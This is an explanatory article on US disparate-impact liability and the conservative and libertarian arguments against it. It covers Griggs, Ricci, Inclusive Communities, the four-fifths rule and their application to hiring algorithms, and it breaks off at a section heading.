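# Conservative and libertarian legal arguments against disparate-impact liability, including for algorithms

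## What disparate-impact liability is and how a claim works

Disparate-impact liability is a rule of United States civil-rights law. It makes a neutral practice unlawful when the practice falls harder on one protected group, such as a race or a sex, and the organisation using it cannot justify it. The person bringing the claim does not have to prove that the organisation meant any harm. The rule grew out of a 1971 Supreme Court decision about a power company's job requirements, and Congress wrote it into the federal employment statute in 1991. It can apply to software that ranks job applicants just as it has applied to diploma requirements and written tests. Conservative and libertarian lawyers have attacked the rule for much of the time since 1971. President Trump sided with them in April 2025, issuing an executive order whose stated policy, as the law firm Parsons Behle (2026) quotes it,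 is "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts". The rule remains law because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination, supports two kinds of claim, which the Supreme Court distinguished in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone differently because of a protected trait. Juffras's *Anti-discrimination Law under the Second Trump Administration Part 2* gives the example of an employer who announces a dislike of women in the workplace and hires a man. Disparate impact concerns a practice that applies to everyone alike but has unequal effects. If a warehouse requires every worker to lift 100 pounds, it will turn away more women than men, regardless of what its managers think of women. Courts therefore examine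 the employer's motive in a treatment case, but look at statistics and the employer's reasons for the practice in an impact case. Under federal law, a victim of intentional discrimination can collect compensatory and punitive damages. Someone who wins on disparate impact alone can get a court order and back pay, but not those damages.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). When the suit began, Duke Power had 95 employees at the Dan River Steam Station, its generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, and 14 of them were Black. Until July 1965, the company openly kept its Black workers in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the plant's other four departments.

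Title VII took effect on 2 July 1965. The company dropped the racial bar but began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor, as it had since 1955 for people starting in the other departments. New hires outside Labor now also needed satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. That September the company began letting existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests: the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett, which covers mechanical comprehension. The pass mark was near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

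These requirements applied to Black and white workers alike, but Black workers were less likely to meet them. The opinion's footnotes, reproduced on FindLaw, cite the 1960 census, which found that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. They also cite a separate case in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett.

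Duke Power had little evidence to offer in response. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve its workforce, but no one had meaningfully studied whether they predicted performance. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do the work and win promotions.

The court of appeals had upheld the requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court left that finding in place but reversed unanimously, with one justice not taking part. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". If a requirement shuts out a protected group, the employer must therefore show that it has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power pointed to section 703(h) of the Act, which allows professionally developed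 ability tests that are not designed, intended or used to discriminate. But the Court gave "great deference" to EEOC guidelines under which the section protects only job-related tests.

Burger also limited the ruling. Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and preference for any group, "minority or majority", is exactly what Congress banned. Employers may still use tests, provided they measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". The clause at issue, section 703(a)(2), forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in ways that cost them opportunities "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Whether those words support a rule about effects has been disputed ever since.

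### The statute and its three steps

Under *Griggs*, employers had to justify their requirements, but courts worked out the details over the next two decades. The Supreme Court changed them in 1989 in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. It held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the worker then had to persuade the court that the justification failed. This was a large shift in practice, because the party with the burden of persuasion loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

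Congress moved the burden back in the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*. The Act added a subsection to Title VII, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), that named disparate impact in the statute for the first time and set out how to prove it. A claim now has three steps.

The worker must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". This means identifying the test, rule or cut-off responsible, not just showing that the workforce is unbalanced. Congress made one exception, which matters a good deal for software. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the worker may challenge the process as a single practice. The employer can end the case at this stage, without having to justify the practice, by demonstrating that it does not cause the disparity.

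If the worker succeeds, the burden passes to the employer to prove the business-necessity defence, which requires it to "demonstrate" that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". "Demonstrate" here means persuade, which reverses the rule in *Wards Cove*. The Act does not define business necessity. Its stated purpose is to restore the concept as *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove* had used it, and Congress named one short memorandum as the only legislative history that courts may consult on the point. How demanding the defence is therefore depends heavily on how the judge reads those earlier cases.

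Even if the employer proves business necessity, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. The alternative must serve the employer's purpose with a smaller gap between groups.

Critics of the doctrine describe much the same sequence, including the America First Policy Institute in *Restoring Equal Treatment Under the Law*, a paper that argues for ending disparate impact. Juffras observes that, in practice, these cases rely on statistics and expert testimony and are not easy for workers to win.

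### The four-fifths rule

The statute does not specify how large a gap must be. The usual test comes from the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to replace two conflicting sets of rules. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb for enforcers, and the ratio alone does not determine whether an employer is liable. The Guidelines also count smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and discount larger gaps based on very few people.

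The Guidelines also describe how employers can validate a test, that is, show that it measures something the job requires. They accept evidence that scores correlate with later performance, that the test is a sample of the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures an underlying trait the job demands.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that they require more of employers than the business-necessity defence does. The federal government's personnel office then removed its references to them, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive provisions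 in November 2026, effective the following January, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal is going to the White House for review. Rescission may not help employers much, because it would take away a method of proof that courts have long accepted. Private plaintiffs could still sue, since the claim and the defence are both in the statute.

### A worked example

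Suppose an employer gets 1,000 applications for a customer-support job, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. A screening model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. That cut-off selects 200 people from group A and 120 from group B, or 40% and 24%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.60, well under 0.80, so the four-fifths rule flags the model. Group B would have needed a rate of 32%, or 160 people, for the model to avoid being flagged.

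Chance does not explain a gap this size. If both groups had the same underlying rate of selection, a difference of 16 percentage points would be about 5.4 standard deviations from the expected difference of zero, and courts commonly start to take a difference seriously at two or three. If an employer instead had ten applicants from each group and picked four from one and two from the other, the ratio of selection rates would be 0.50, which looks worse, but the difference would be only about one standard deviation and could easily be luck.

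So the rejected applicants probably win the first step, and the employer's best chance is at the second. It could take several hundred people it hired before it had the model, score their old applications, and compare the scores with how they did. If 80% of those who scored 70 or above were meeting their targets after a year, but only 50% of those who scored lower, that would be good evidence that the score is job related. The employer would also want to defend the cut-off, because a model can predict performance well while a cut-off of 70 still excludes many people who scored 62 and would have done the job well. The evidence also has to concern this job, so a study of sales staff at another company would not help much.

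If the court accepts the validation, the applicants must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Their expert might rebuild the model without using gaps in employment history and find that it predicts performance just as well.

| Version of the model | Group A selected | Group B selected | Rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 200 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 40% and 24% | 0.60 |
| Without employment gaps | 180 of 500 | 140 of 500 | 36% and 28% | 0.78 |

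The second version still fails the four-fifths rule, but it can qualify as an alternative because it only has to narrow the gap while serving the employer equally well. The employer can respond by showing that the rebuilt model picks worse employees, or it can adopt that model. If the applicants find no alternative that works, the employer wins and can keep the original model, despite its 0.60 ratio, without liability.

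The employer may not keep the model and lower the cut-off to 62 for group B alone, because another provision of the 1991 Act forbids adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

### Other fields, and algorithms that never see race

The theory is most developed in employment law, but it has spread to housing, lending and federally funded programmes. In 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court upheld its use under the Fair Housing Act. Regulators long applied it to lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether that statute supports it, and the federal consumer-finance bureau moved to abandon it in November 2025. Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers programmes that take federal money, bans only intentional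 discrimination, but agencies issued regulations that also cover discriminatory effects. Private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce those regulations in court since 2001, and the Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025.

A model that never receives an applicant's race is hard to attack as disparate treatment, because it treats applicants with identical files the same. But postcodes, colleges, employment gaps and past job titles all correlate with race or sex to some degree, and a model trained on an employer's past decisions will use whatever helps it reproduce them. Disparate-impact liability depends on who is selected, so leaving race out of the inputs is no defence. Duke Power's diploma rule did not mention race either. The EEOC applied this reasoning in guidance that treated algorithmic hiring tools as selection procedures under Title VII, like any written test. It removed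 guidance on AI hiring tools from its website after the April 2025 order, as Juffras reports, but that did not change the statute.

Conservative and libertarian lawyers make three main objections to disparate-impact liability. Some, like Morenoff (2026), who directs the American Civil Rights Project, argue that the theory has no basis in the text of section 703(a)(2). Others, now including the Office of Legal Counsel, argue that liability without any inference of intent conflicts with equal protection, the constitutional limit on the government's use of race. The third objection is that an employer facing a 0.60 ratio and an expensive trial may decide it is cheaper to move toward a hiring quota, even though no law requires one.

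## The argument that Congress never enacted it and that it reaches almost everything

The case against disparate impact as a reading of Title VII rests on the words "because of", which appear in both halves of section 703(a). The first half forbids an employer to fire, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The second half, the clause behind *Griggs*, covers classifications that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, again "because of" one of those traits. Everyone accepts that the first half requires a discriminatory motive. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), argued that the phrase must mean the same thing in the second. On this reading, an employer who requires a diploma because graduates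 seem to work harder has acted because of the diploma, not because of race.

Defenders reply that the second half has a different structure. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case about an age-discrimination statute with nearly identical wording, four justices observed that the employer's act concerns employees in general, while the harm falls on one person "because of such individual's age". On that reading, the phrase ties the trait to the harm, and the employer's thinking does not matter. A Black worker who had gone to a segregated school and then failed Duke Power's tests lost a promotion because of race in a fairly ordinary sense, even if no manager had race in mind. This reading is tenable, though most people would hardly think of it first. Chief Justice Burger did not offer it in *Griggs*, where he quoted the clause in a footnote but did not analyze its wording. Justice Scalia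 supplied the fifth vote in *Smith* only because he thought the wording ambiguous and deferred to the EEOC. The Court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024 but left its earlier decisions in place.

The same dispute arises over section 703(h), which protects ability tests that are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Critics read all three verbs as describing a purpose. The *Griggs* Court emphasized "used", so a test that excluded Black applicants without measuring their ability to do the job could lose that protection whatever the employer intended.

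### What the senators expected in 1964

Much of the critics' history of the Act comes from Gail Heriot, a retired law professor at the University of San Diego. *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, her 2020 article, is the source for much of Morenoff's account of the Senate debate. Heriot served on the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, from 2007 to 2025, according to the Federalist Society. She now chairs the board of the American Civil Rights Project, which Morenoff directs.

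While the Senate was debating the bill, an Illinois hearing examiner ruled that Motorola could not give job applicants a general intelligence test. The examiner found no intent to discriminate, but reasoned that Black applicants had not received the schooling they needed to do well. According to Morenoff, no senator defended the ruling, and they argued over whether the federal bill would allow similar rulings. *Brief Amici Curiae of Gail Heriot and Peter Kirsanow*, filed in *Inclusive Communities* when both sat on the Commission, describes how the bill's supporters tried to reassure their colleagues. Senators Case and Clark, who managed the bill on the floor, circulated a memorandum saying that an employer "may set his qualifications as high as he likes". Senator Tower added the clause on testing. Senator Dirksen, whose support the bill needed to survive a filibuster, had "intentionally"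 added to section 706(g), which sets out what courts can order. Senator Hubert Humphrey then told the Senate that "inadvertent or accidental discrimination will not violate the title".

Congress also denied the EEOC the power to write substantive regulations, so the agency issued guidelines instead. Alfred Blumrosen, one of its first senior officials, later wrote that "creative interpretation" of Title VII could solve most of the agency's problems and that courts would uphold it. In 1968 Commissioner Samuel Jackson explained that the EEOC had come to treat criteria with a racial effect and no convincing business motive as unlawful "in addition to discrimination in employment". Heriot and Kirsanow take that phrase as close to a confession. In his dissent, Thomas drew on both officials' writings and called *Griggs* the triumph of an agency's preferences over what Congress had enacted.

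Some of the legislative history supports *Griggs*. Burger pointed out in the opinion that the Senate had voted down Tower's first draft after Case warned that it would protect any professionally designed test, good or bad, and had accepted only a narrower one. The Dirksen amendment governs remedies, and Heriot and Kirsanow concede in a footnote that it is "not in perfect harmony" with Humphrey's broader explanation. Lower courts also came to read "intentionally" as requiring only that the employer adopt the practice on purpose. Still, the critics have much the stronger argument about what senators thought they were voting for. Thomas was able to quote William Eskridge, a scholar who defends the result in *Griggs* but concedes that it could be called a "significant leap away" from what the enacting Congress expected. This history cannot settle whether later Congresses accepted that departure.

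### Inclusive Communities

The Supreme Court faced that question in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The federal government gives states tax credits to distribute to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Dallas nonprofit that helps poor families find homes, sued the Texas agency that distributes the credits, alleging that it gave too many to housing in Black inner-city areas and too few to housing in white suburbs. Between 1999 and 2008 the agency had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10% white, against 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. In the city of Dallas, 92.29% of the tax-credit units were in census tracts where white residents were a minority. The trial judge ruled for the nonprofit because the agency had not proved that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The appeals court reversed because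 a new federal housing regulation put that burden on the plaintiff, but it agreed that the Act allowed disparate-impact claims.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, also agreed. The Act forbids refusing to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, and Kennedy read those words as a catch-all about results, like "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII. He put more weight on Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act. By then, all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had allowed disparate-impact claims, and Congress left the operative words unchanged. It also added three exemptions, one of which lets landlords turn away people with convictions for making or distributing drugs. A landlord who does that is not acting because of race, so the exemption would have been unnecessary if the Act covered only intentional discrimination.

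Having upheld the theory, Kennedy fenced it in:

- A statistical gap is not enough. The plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it caused the gap, and a one-off decision about where to put a building may not count as a policy.
- Housing authorities and developers must have room to explain the valid interest their policy serves. Only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" break the law.
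- Courts should examine claims early, and any remedy should concentrate on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means.

Kennedy wrote that without such limits, defendants might adopt racial quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. He also doubted the case before him, which looked to him like an attempt to second-guess a choice between two reasonable policies. In 2016 the trial judge dismissed the nonprofit's claim for failing to meet the causation requirement.

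Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia and Thomas joined, opened with *Gallagher v. Magner* (2010), a case about housing-code enforcement in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city had enforced its code aggressively against landlords whose buildings had rodents, broken locks and no heat. Repairs raised rents, which hurt poor tenants most, and those tenants were disproportionately members of minorities. A federal appeals court let a disparate-impact claim against the city go forward, though it agreed that nothing suggested discriminatory intent. "Something has gone badly awry", Alito wrote, when a city "can't even make slumlords kill rats without fear of a lawsuit". Kennedy answered that the appeals court had ruled without the limits he was now announcing, and that the parties had settled before a final ruling on the city's liability.

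On the text, Alito noted that 14 *Washington Post* articles used "because of" on the day of oral argument, each time to link an action with the reason for it. He added that most first-round picks in that year's professional football draft belonged to racial minorities, and that nobody would say the teams had denied places to white players because of their race.

Alito's answer on the 1988 amendments is the more interesting part, because a similar dispute has arisen over Title VII. Shortly before Congress acted, the federal government had told the Supreme Court that the Fair Housing Act reached only intentional discrimination, and President Reagan repeated that view when he signed the amendments, so nobody could have thought the matter settled. Alito therefore read the exemptions as a compromise in which supporters of disparate impact kept the appeals-court rulings and opponents got some protection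 until the Supreme Court decided the question. That account of 1988 seems at least as good as Kennedy's, though the exemptions would have little effect if Alito was right about the rest of the Act.

Alito also thought the theory put housing agencies in an impossible position. One party in the case wanted more credits for the suburbs, another wanted them for run-down neighbourhoods, and either could bring a disparate-impact suit if the agency favoured the other.

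Thomas wrote separately to attack *Griggs* itself, whose foundation he called "made of sand". He objected to its origins at the EEOC and to an assumption he saw behind it, that without discrimination every institution would mirror the population. He argued that few societies have ever looked like that, and cited the palace medical staff of the seventeenth-century Ottoman Empire, which had 41 Jews and 21 Muslims, and the National Basketball Association, where over 70% of players had been Black for about 25 years. In his view, an imbalance cannot serve as proof of discrimination because it may also come from any number of innocent choices.

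This is plainly right as a point about statistics, and Kennedy accepted much of it in his causation rule. But causation here has a narrower meaning than Thomas's examples suggest. A plaintiff has to show that the employer's test produced the employer's gap, but not why the groups scored differently. Someone who thinks only discrimination is wrong will find that unsatisfying. A defender would say that the law targets barriers that serve no purpose, and that a pointless test is worth removing regardless of who caused the difference in scores.

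### Whether the 1991 Act made up for it

The obvious reply to the claim that *Griggs* misread the 1964 Act is that Congress adopted the doctrine in 1991. Heriot and Kirsanow more or less grant this in their brief, where they date Congress's acquiescence to that year, but they argue that the result is bad policy and probably unconstitutional.

Morenoff maintains that "no Congress ever passed, no President ever signed" any language outlawing practices for their unequal effects. The 1991 Act did not change the prohibitions in section 703(a). It added 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k), under which an unlawful practice based on disparate impact "is established under this subchapter only if" the plaintiff meets the listed requirements. Read strictly, "only if" sets a necessary condition for liability but does not itself create liability.

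But anyone who read that rule would assume that they may, and the rest of the 1991 Act makes the strict reading hard to sustain. A later paragraph of the same subsection makes a rule against hiring current users of illegal drugs unlawful only if the employer adopts or applies it with intent to discriminate. That exception would be pointless if every claim already required intent. The section on damages excludes any "employment practice that is unlawful because of its disparate impact", which implies that some practices are unlawful for that reason. And the Act's stated purposes include confirming "statutory authority" for disparate-impact suits.

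Morenoff can answer, as Alito did, that Congress does not enact a rule by assuming it exists. But in 1988 Congress added three exemptions to a statute that never mentioned disparate impact, while in 1991 it named the claim, allocated the burdens of proof, created an exception and set the remedy. In *Ricci*, five justices, including Thomas and Alito, described the 1991 Act as "codifying the prohibition on disparate-impact discrimination". The Court could still accept Morenoff's argument, but it would have to hold that Congress did all this for a claim that did not exist, which makes this the weakest part of the textual case.

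Morenoff reads section 703(a)(2) as barring employers from classifying workers by race whenever that tends to harm the workers. Under that reading, he argues, the EEOC could no longer require companies to report the race and sex of their employees, and those reports supply much of the evidence for disparate-impact claims.

### Whether everything has a disparate impact

Heriot's second argument, which doesn't depend on whether Congress enacted the doctrine, is that practically every qualification an employer has ever used puts some protected group at a disadvantage. Heriot has offered $10,000 to anyone who can name an exception. The brief with Kirsanow gives examples: Unitarians are more likely than Baptists to have degrees, Cambodian Americans are more likely than most people to have worked in a doughnut shop, and Muslims are unlikely to know much about wine. They argue that the four-fifths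 rule doesn't help much, because with many ethnic groups to compare, some group's selection rate will nearly always fall below 80% of the highest group's, and an employer can't know the rates until after it has used the test. The rule also doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

They add that if every practice is suspect, an employer's risk depends on whom the EEOC decides to pursue, so sensible employers will avoid antagonising it. They call partial enforcement "an opportunity for political favoritism". Events since April 2025 partly support them, though the change in enforcement has favoured employers. The statute is the same, but an employer's exposure to a disparate-impact case brought by the federal government has fallen sharply because a different president holds office. Private plaintiffs can still sue, which limits how much any administration can change the law's effect through enforcement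 alone.

The premise is probably true, or nearly so, but it does not make almost everything presumptively illegal. The law presumes nothing against an employer until a plaintiff has linked a particular practice to a gap too large to be chance, and a doughnut shop can easily explain why it wants someone who has made doughnuts. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) makes the same point from the perspective of lawyers who advise companies. It says the law requires an employer to explain why a policy that screens out a group is necessary, not to hire more people from that group.

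Heriot and Kirsanow answer that most employers cannot afford to give that explanation. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Supreme Court rejected a validation study by an industrial psychologist the company had hired, partly because it did not cover each type of job. As they read the case, a bank that wanted its tellers to have finished high school would need proof that graduates make better tellers at that bank, and few employers have enough employees to produce such statistics. This is a real difficulty for small firms, but they somewhat overstate it, because the Uniform Guidelines also accept a test that samples the work itself, which needs no statistical study.

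In *Fight Bias and Legalize Meritocracy*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank where Heriot and Morenoff also hold positions, VerBruggen (2025) argues that employers have a clear incentive to pick whatever criteria minimise disparities, "even if they are less effective". In principle, an employer has to give up a selection method only when another works equally well with a smaller gap, but a suit brings legal bills and bad publicity, and a judge may disagree about which method is better. VerBruggen also finds the case law arbitrary. In the 1970s the Supreme Court struck down Alabama's height and weight minimums for prison guards but let New York's transit system refuse to hire anyone taking methadone, while an appeals court rejected one company's blanket ban on people with criminal records.

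VerBruggen also acknowledges that employers "still win most of the suits they defend", which counts against the idea that the defence is out of reach. It does not refute his argument, which concerns employers who change their methods to avoid being sued and so are not counted in the win rate. But he is predicting their behaviour from incentives, and court records cannot show how many employers behave as he expects.

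Criminal records offer a better test of whether the doctrine can backfire. In 2012 the EEOC warned employers that screening out applicants with records could create disparate-impact liability. Heriot and Kirsanow feared that employers who felt unable to check would avoid hiring from groups they associated with crime. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr later found a similar effect in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after new laws stopped application forms from asking about convictions. Among employers that had to drop the question, white applicants' lead in callbacks over similar Black applicants grew from 7% to 43%. Because those laws banned the question from application forms, whereas the EEOC only asked employers to justify their screening, the experiment is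 better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much effect the guidance had.

VerBruggen's report calls for continued efforts, using audits and careful data analysis, to find and eliminate bias against Black Americans and other minorities, and for taking bias against white and Asian Americans equally seriously. It cites an audit by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), which sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the country's largest companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. VerBruggen thinks this kind of bias explains little of the overall gap between racial groups, which he attributes more to education, skills and family structure. An audit like this detects disparate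 treatment, since the applications differ only in the name, but it would miss a diploma rule that a company applied to everyone, the sort of practice at issue in *Griggs*.

### The objection from freedom of contract

Libertarians of an older school object to more than disparate-impact liability. Richard Epstein, a law professor, argued in *Forbidden Grounds* (1992) for repealing Title VII as it applies to private employers in competitive markets. He argued that people should be free to work with whomever they choose, for good reasons, bad reasons or none, so long as nobody uses force or fraud. In his view, competition protects workers better than lawsuits do, because an employer who rejects good workers over their race loses them to rivals. Epstein would keep the ban on discrimination by governments and monopolies, whose victims have nowhere else to go. He would also let private employers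 prefer minority applicants.

Epstein therefore disagrees with the other critics about what is wrong with *Griggs*. Thomas, Heriot and VerBruggen want a ban on intentional discrimination and object that disparate impact corrupts it. Epstein thinks the ban itself is the mistake, and that disparate impact makes it worse by having courts decide which qualifications a business needs.

The usual reply is historical. James Heckman and Brook Payner found in a 1989 study of South Carolina that the highly competitive textile industry had employed few Black workers for half a century and began hiring them in large numbers only around 1965, when federal pressure began. Epstein attributes such gains to the collapse of Jim Crow, which had controlled employers through state law and violence that the state tolerated, so he counts them as a victory over government coercion. He has a point, since a South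 Carolina statute had required segregation in the mills. But it is hard to know how quickly private employers would have changed if Congress had struck down the state laws without regulating the employers themselves, and few of today's critics propose trying that approach.

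## The argument that it violates equal protection

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. The challenger must prove a discriminatory purpose. Critics of disparate-impact liability use that principle against it, arguing that a law against unequal effects makes employers act on race, and that the government may not push anyone to do that unless the law survives strict scrutiny. Courts apply this test when the government uses race. It requires a compelling interest and means narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. If the critics are right, clear drafting by Congress in the 1991 Act would do little to save the liability.

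### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write them. The firm interviewed serving officers and rode along with them to learn what the jobs required, deliberately oversampling minority firefighters, and drew its written questions from manuals that candidates had three months to study. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the results:

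| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64.0% | |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

Every ratio fell well below the four-fifths line. Passing was also not enough for promotion, because the city charter required New Haven to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. Ten candidates, all white, were therefore eligible for the eight open lieutenant posts, and nine candidates, seven white and two Hispanic, were eligible for the seven captain posts.

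Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. After five public meetings, the civil service board split two to two, so the results did not stand and nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbour to read the study materials onto tape and had studied 8 to 13 hours a day.

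The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that New Haven had treated everyone alike by throwing out everyone's scores. Justice Kennedy, writing for five justices, disagreed because the city had discarded the scores on the ground that the top scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful excuse. The firefighters argued that fear of disparate-impact liability could never excuse it. Kennedy rejected that argument because Congress had banned both kinds of discrimination and courts had to give effect to both bans. He also rejected the city's argument that an honest fear of liability should be enough, because employers would then discard good tests at the first sign of a racial gap in scores, producing "a de facto quota system".

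Kennedy took the standard from equal-protection cases about government efforts to remedy past discrimination. Before an employer takes a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability, it needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A statistical gap falls far short of that, because it is only the first step of a claim. Kennedy found no strong evidence that New Haven's exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. He also noted that the city had never asked the consultants for their report on the exams' validity.

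Kennedy decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. He also allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

### Scalia's concurrence

Justice Scalia joined the opinion but wrote separately, for himself alone, that it "merely postpones the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. His argument runs as follows:

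1. Title VII requires employers to change a practice that would otherwise make them liable for its disparate impact. To comply, they must look at outcomes by race and make decisions because of them, so the law places "a racial thumb on the scales".
2. Decisions made because of racial outcomes are discriminatory, as the Court had just held about New Haven.
3. The federal government may not discriminate by race, so it may not require employers to do it either.
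4. It does not help that the law never orders a quota. An employer that designs its hiring criteria to reach a racial target is still discriminating, "just one step up the chain". Good intentions do not help either, because the Court applies strict scrutiny to benign uses of race as well.

Scalia then considered whether the law might survive if courts treated it as an evidentiary tool, a way to "smoke out" employers who hide intentional discrimination. But a rule with only that aim would let employers clear themselves by proving good faith, and Title VII has no such defence. He qualified this objection with "arguably" and called the constitutional question "not an easy one".

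### Marcus, Heriot and the Pacific Legal Foundation

Kenneth Marcus, a civil-rights lawyer who had filed a brief for the firefighters, developed Scalia's suggestion in *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009), an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He distinguishes three functions of the law. The first is to expose intentional or unconscious bias that nobody could prove directly, which he accepts as a compelling interest. The second is to even out gaps that no bias produced, which he does not consider a compelling interest. The third is to break down habits such as promoting people who "fit" a workplace culture that grew up around white men. Marcus thinks Congress cannot require employers to do this, but that they may do it voluntarily if they give nobody a racial preference. Because the statute serves all three functions, he concludes that the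 courts must narrow it or strike it down, and that Congress could best save it by adding an exception for employers who act in good faith.

Marcus suspects that some supporters of the 1991 Act wanted racial balance for its own sake. He cites Boyden Gray, a former White House counsel, who recalled a prominent advocate of the disparate-impact provision asking for "a generation of proportional hiring". One advocate's remark is weak evidence of what Congress intended, especially since Marcus notes that Congress removed many provisions that would have pushed employers harder toward proportional hiring.

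Marcus is more persuasive about *Ricci* itself, where he criticises the side he supported. He calls Kennedy "flatly wrong" to say that New Haven had nothing beyond a statistical gap. Nearby Bridgeport had given more weight to its oral exam, with good results for minority candidates. Marcus thinks New Haven could well have lost a disparate-impact suit for failing to consider such alternatives. The pressure Scalia described is real if a city can spend $100,000 on a carefully built exam and still face a serious risk of liability.

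In *Disparate Impact and the Soft Coercion of the Uniform Guidelines*, an essay for SCOTUSblog, Heriot argues that few employers challenged the law because the 1978 Guidelines gave them a safe harbour. Federal agencies would generally leave an employer alone if its overall hiring matched the local labour market, even if individual tests had a disparate impact. Employers could therefore avoid an expensive fight by keeping their hiring in line with that market, a pressure Heriot calls "soft coercion". On this view, the affirmative-action plans that employers adopted in those years, which the Supreme Court allowed as voluntary in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), were not really voluntary. The people who lost out rarely sued because they never learned that an employer had dropped a test they would have passed; *Ricci* was unusual because the dispute played out at public meetings.

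This explains the long silence well, though the essay gives no figures on how many employers accepted the bargain. The bargain also protected employers less than Heriot suggests, because it covered only federal enforcement. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced workforce is no defence when rejected applicants sue over a particular test.

The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm that represents clients without charge, puts the argument more starkly. Fa (2014), in *How would you avoid disparate impact liability?*, imagines an employer who gives 100 applicants a test that everyone agrees is fair, hires the top 20, and then learns that one group's pass rate was too low. Fa concludes that the only sure way to avoid liability is to "ensure a particular racial balance", and that the law therefore encourages the kind of hidden discrimination it should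 detect. This overstates the employer's problem. Fa writes that an employer who proves its test necessary still breaks the law if the government can think up a better one, but omits that the employer is liable only if it refuses to adopt the better test. Still, the word "sure" matters, because even a good defence costs money to present.

### Whether removing a barrier is discrimination

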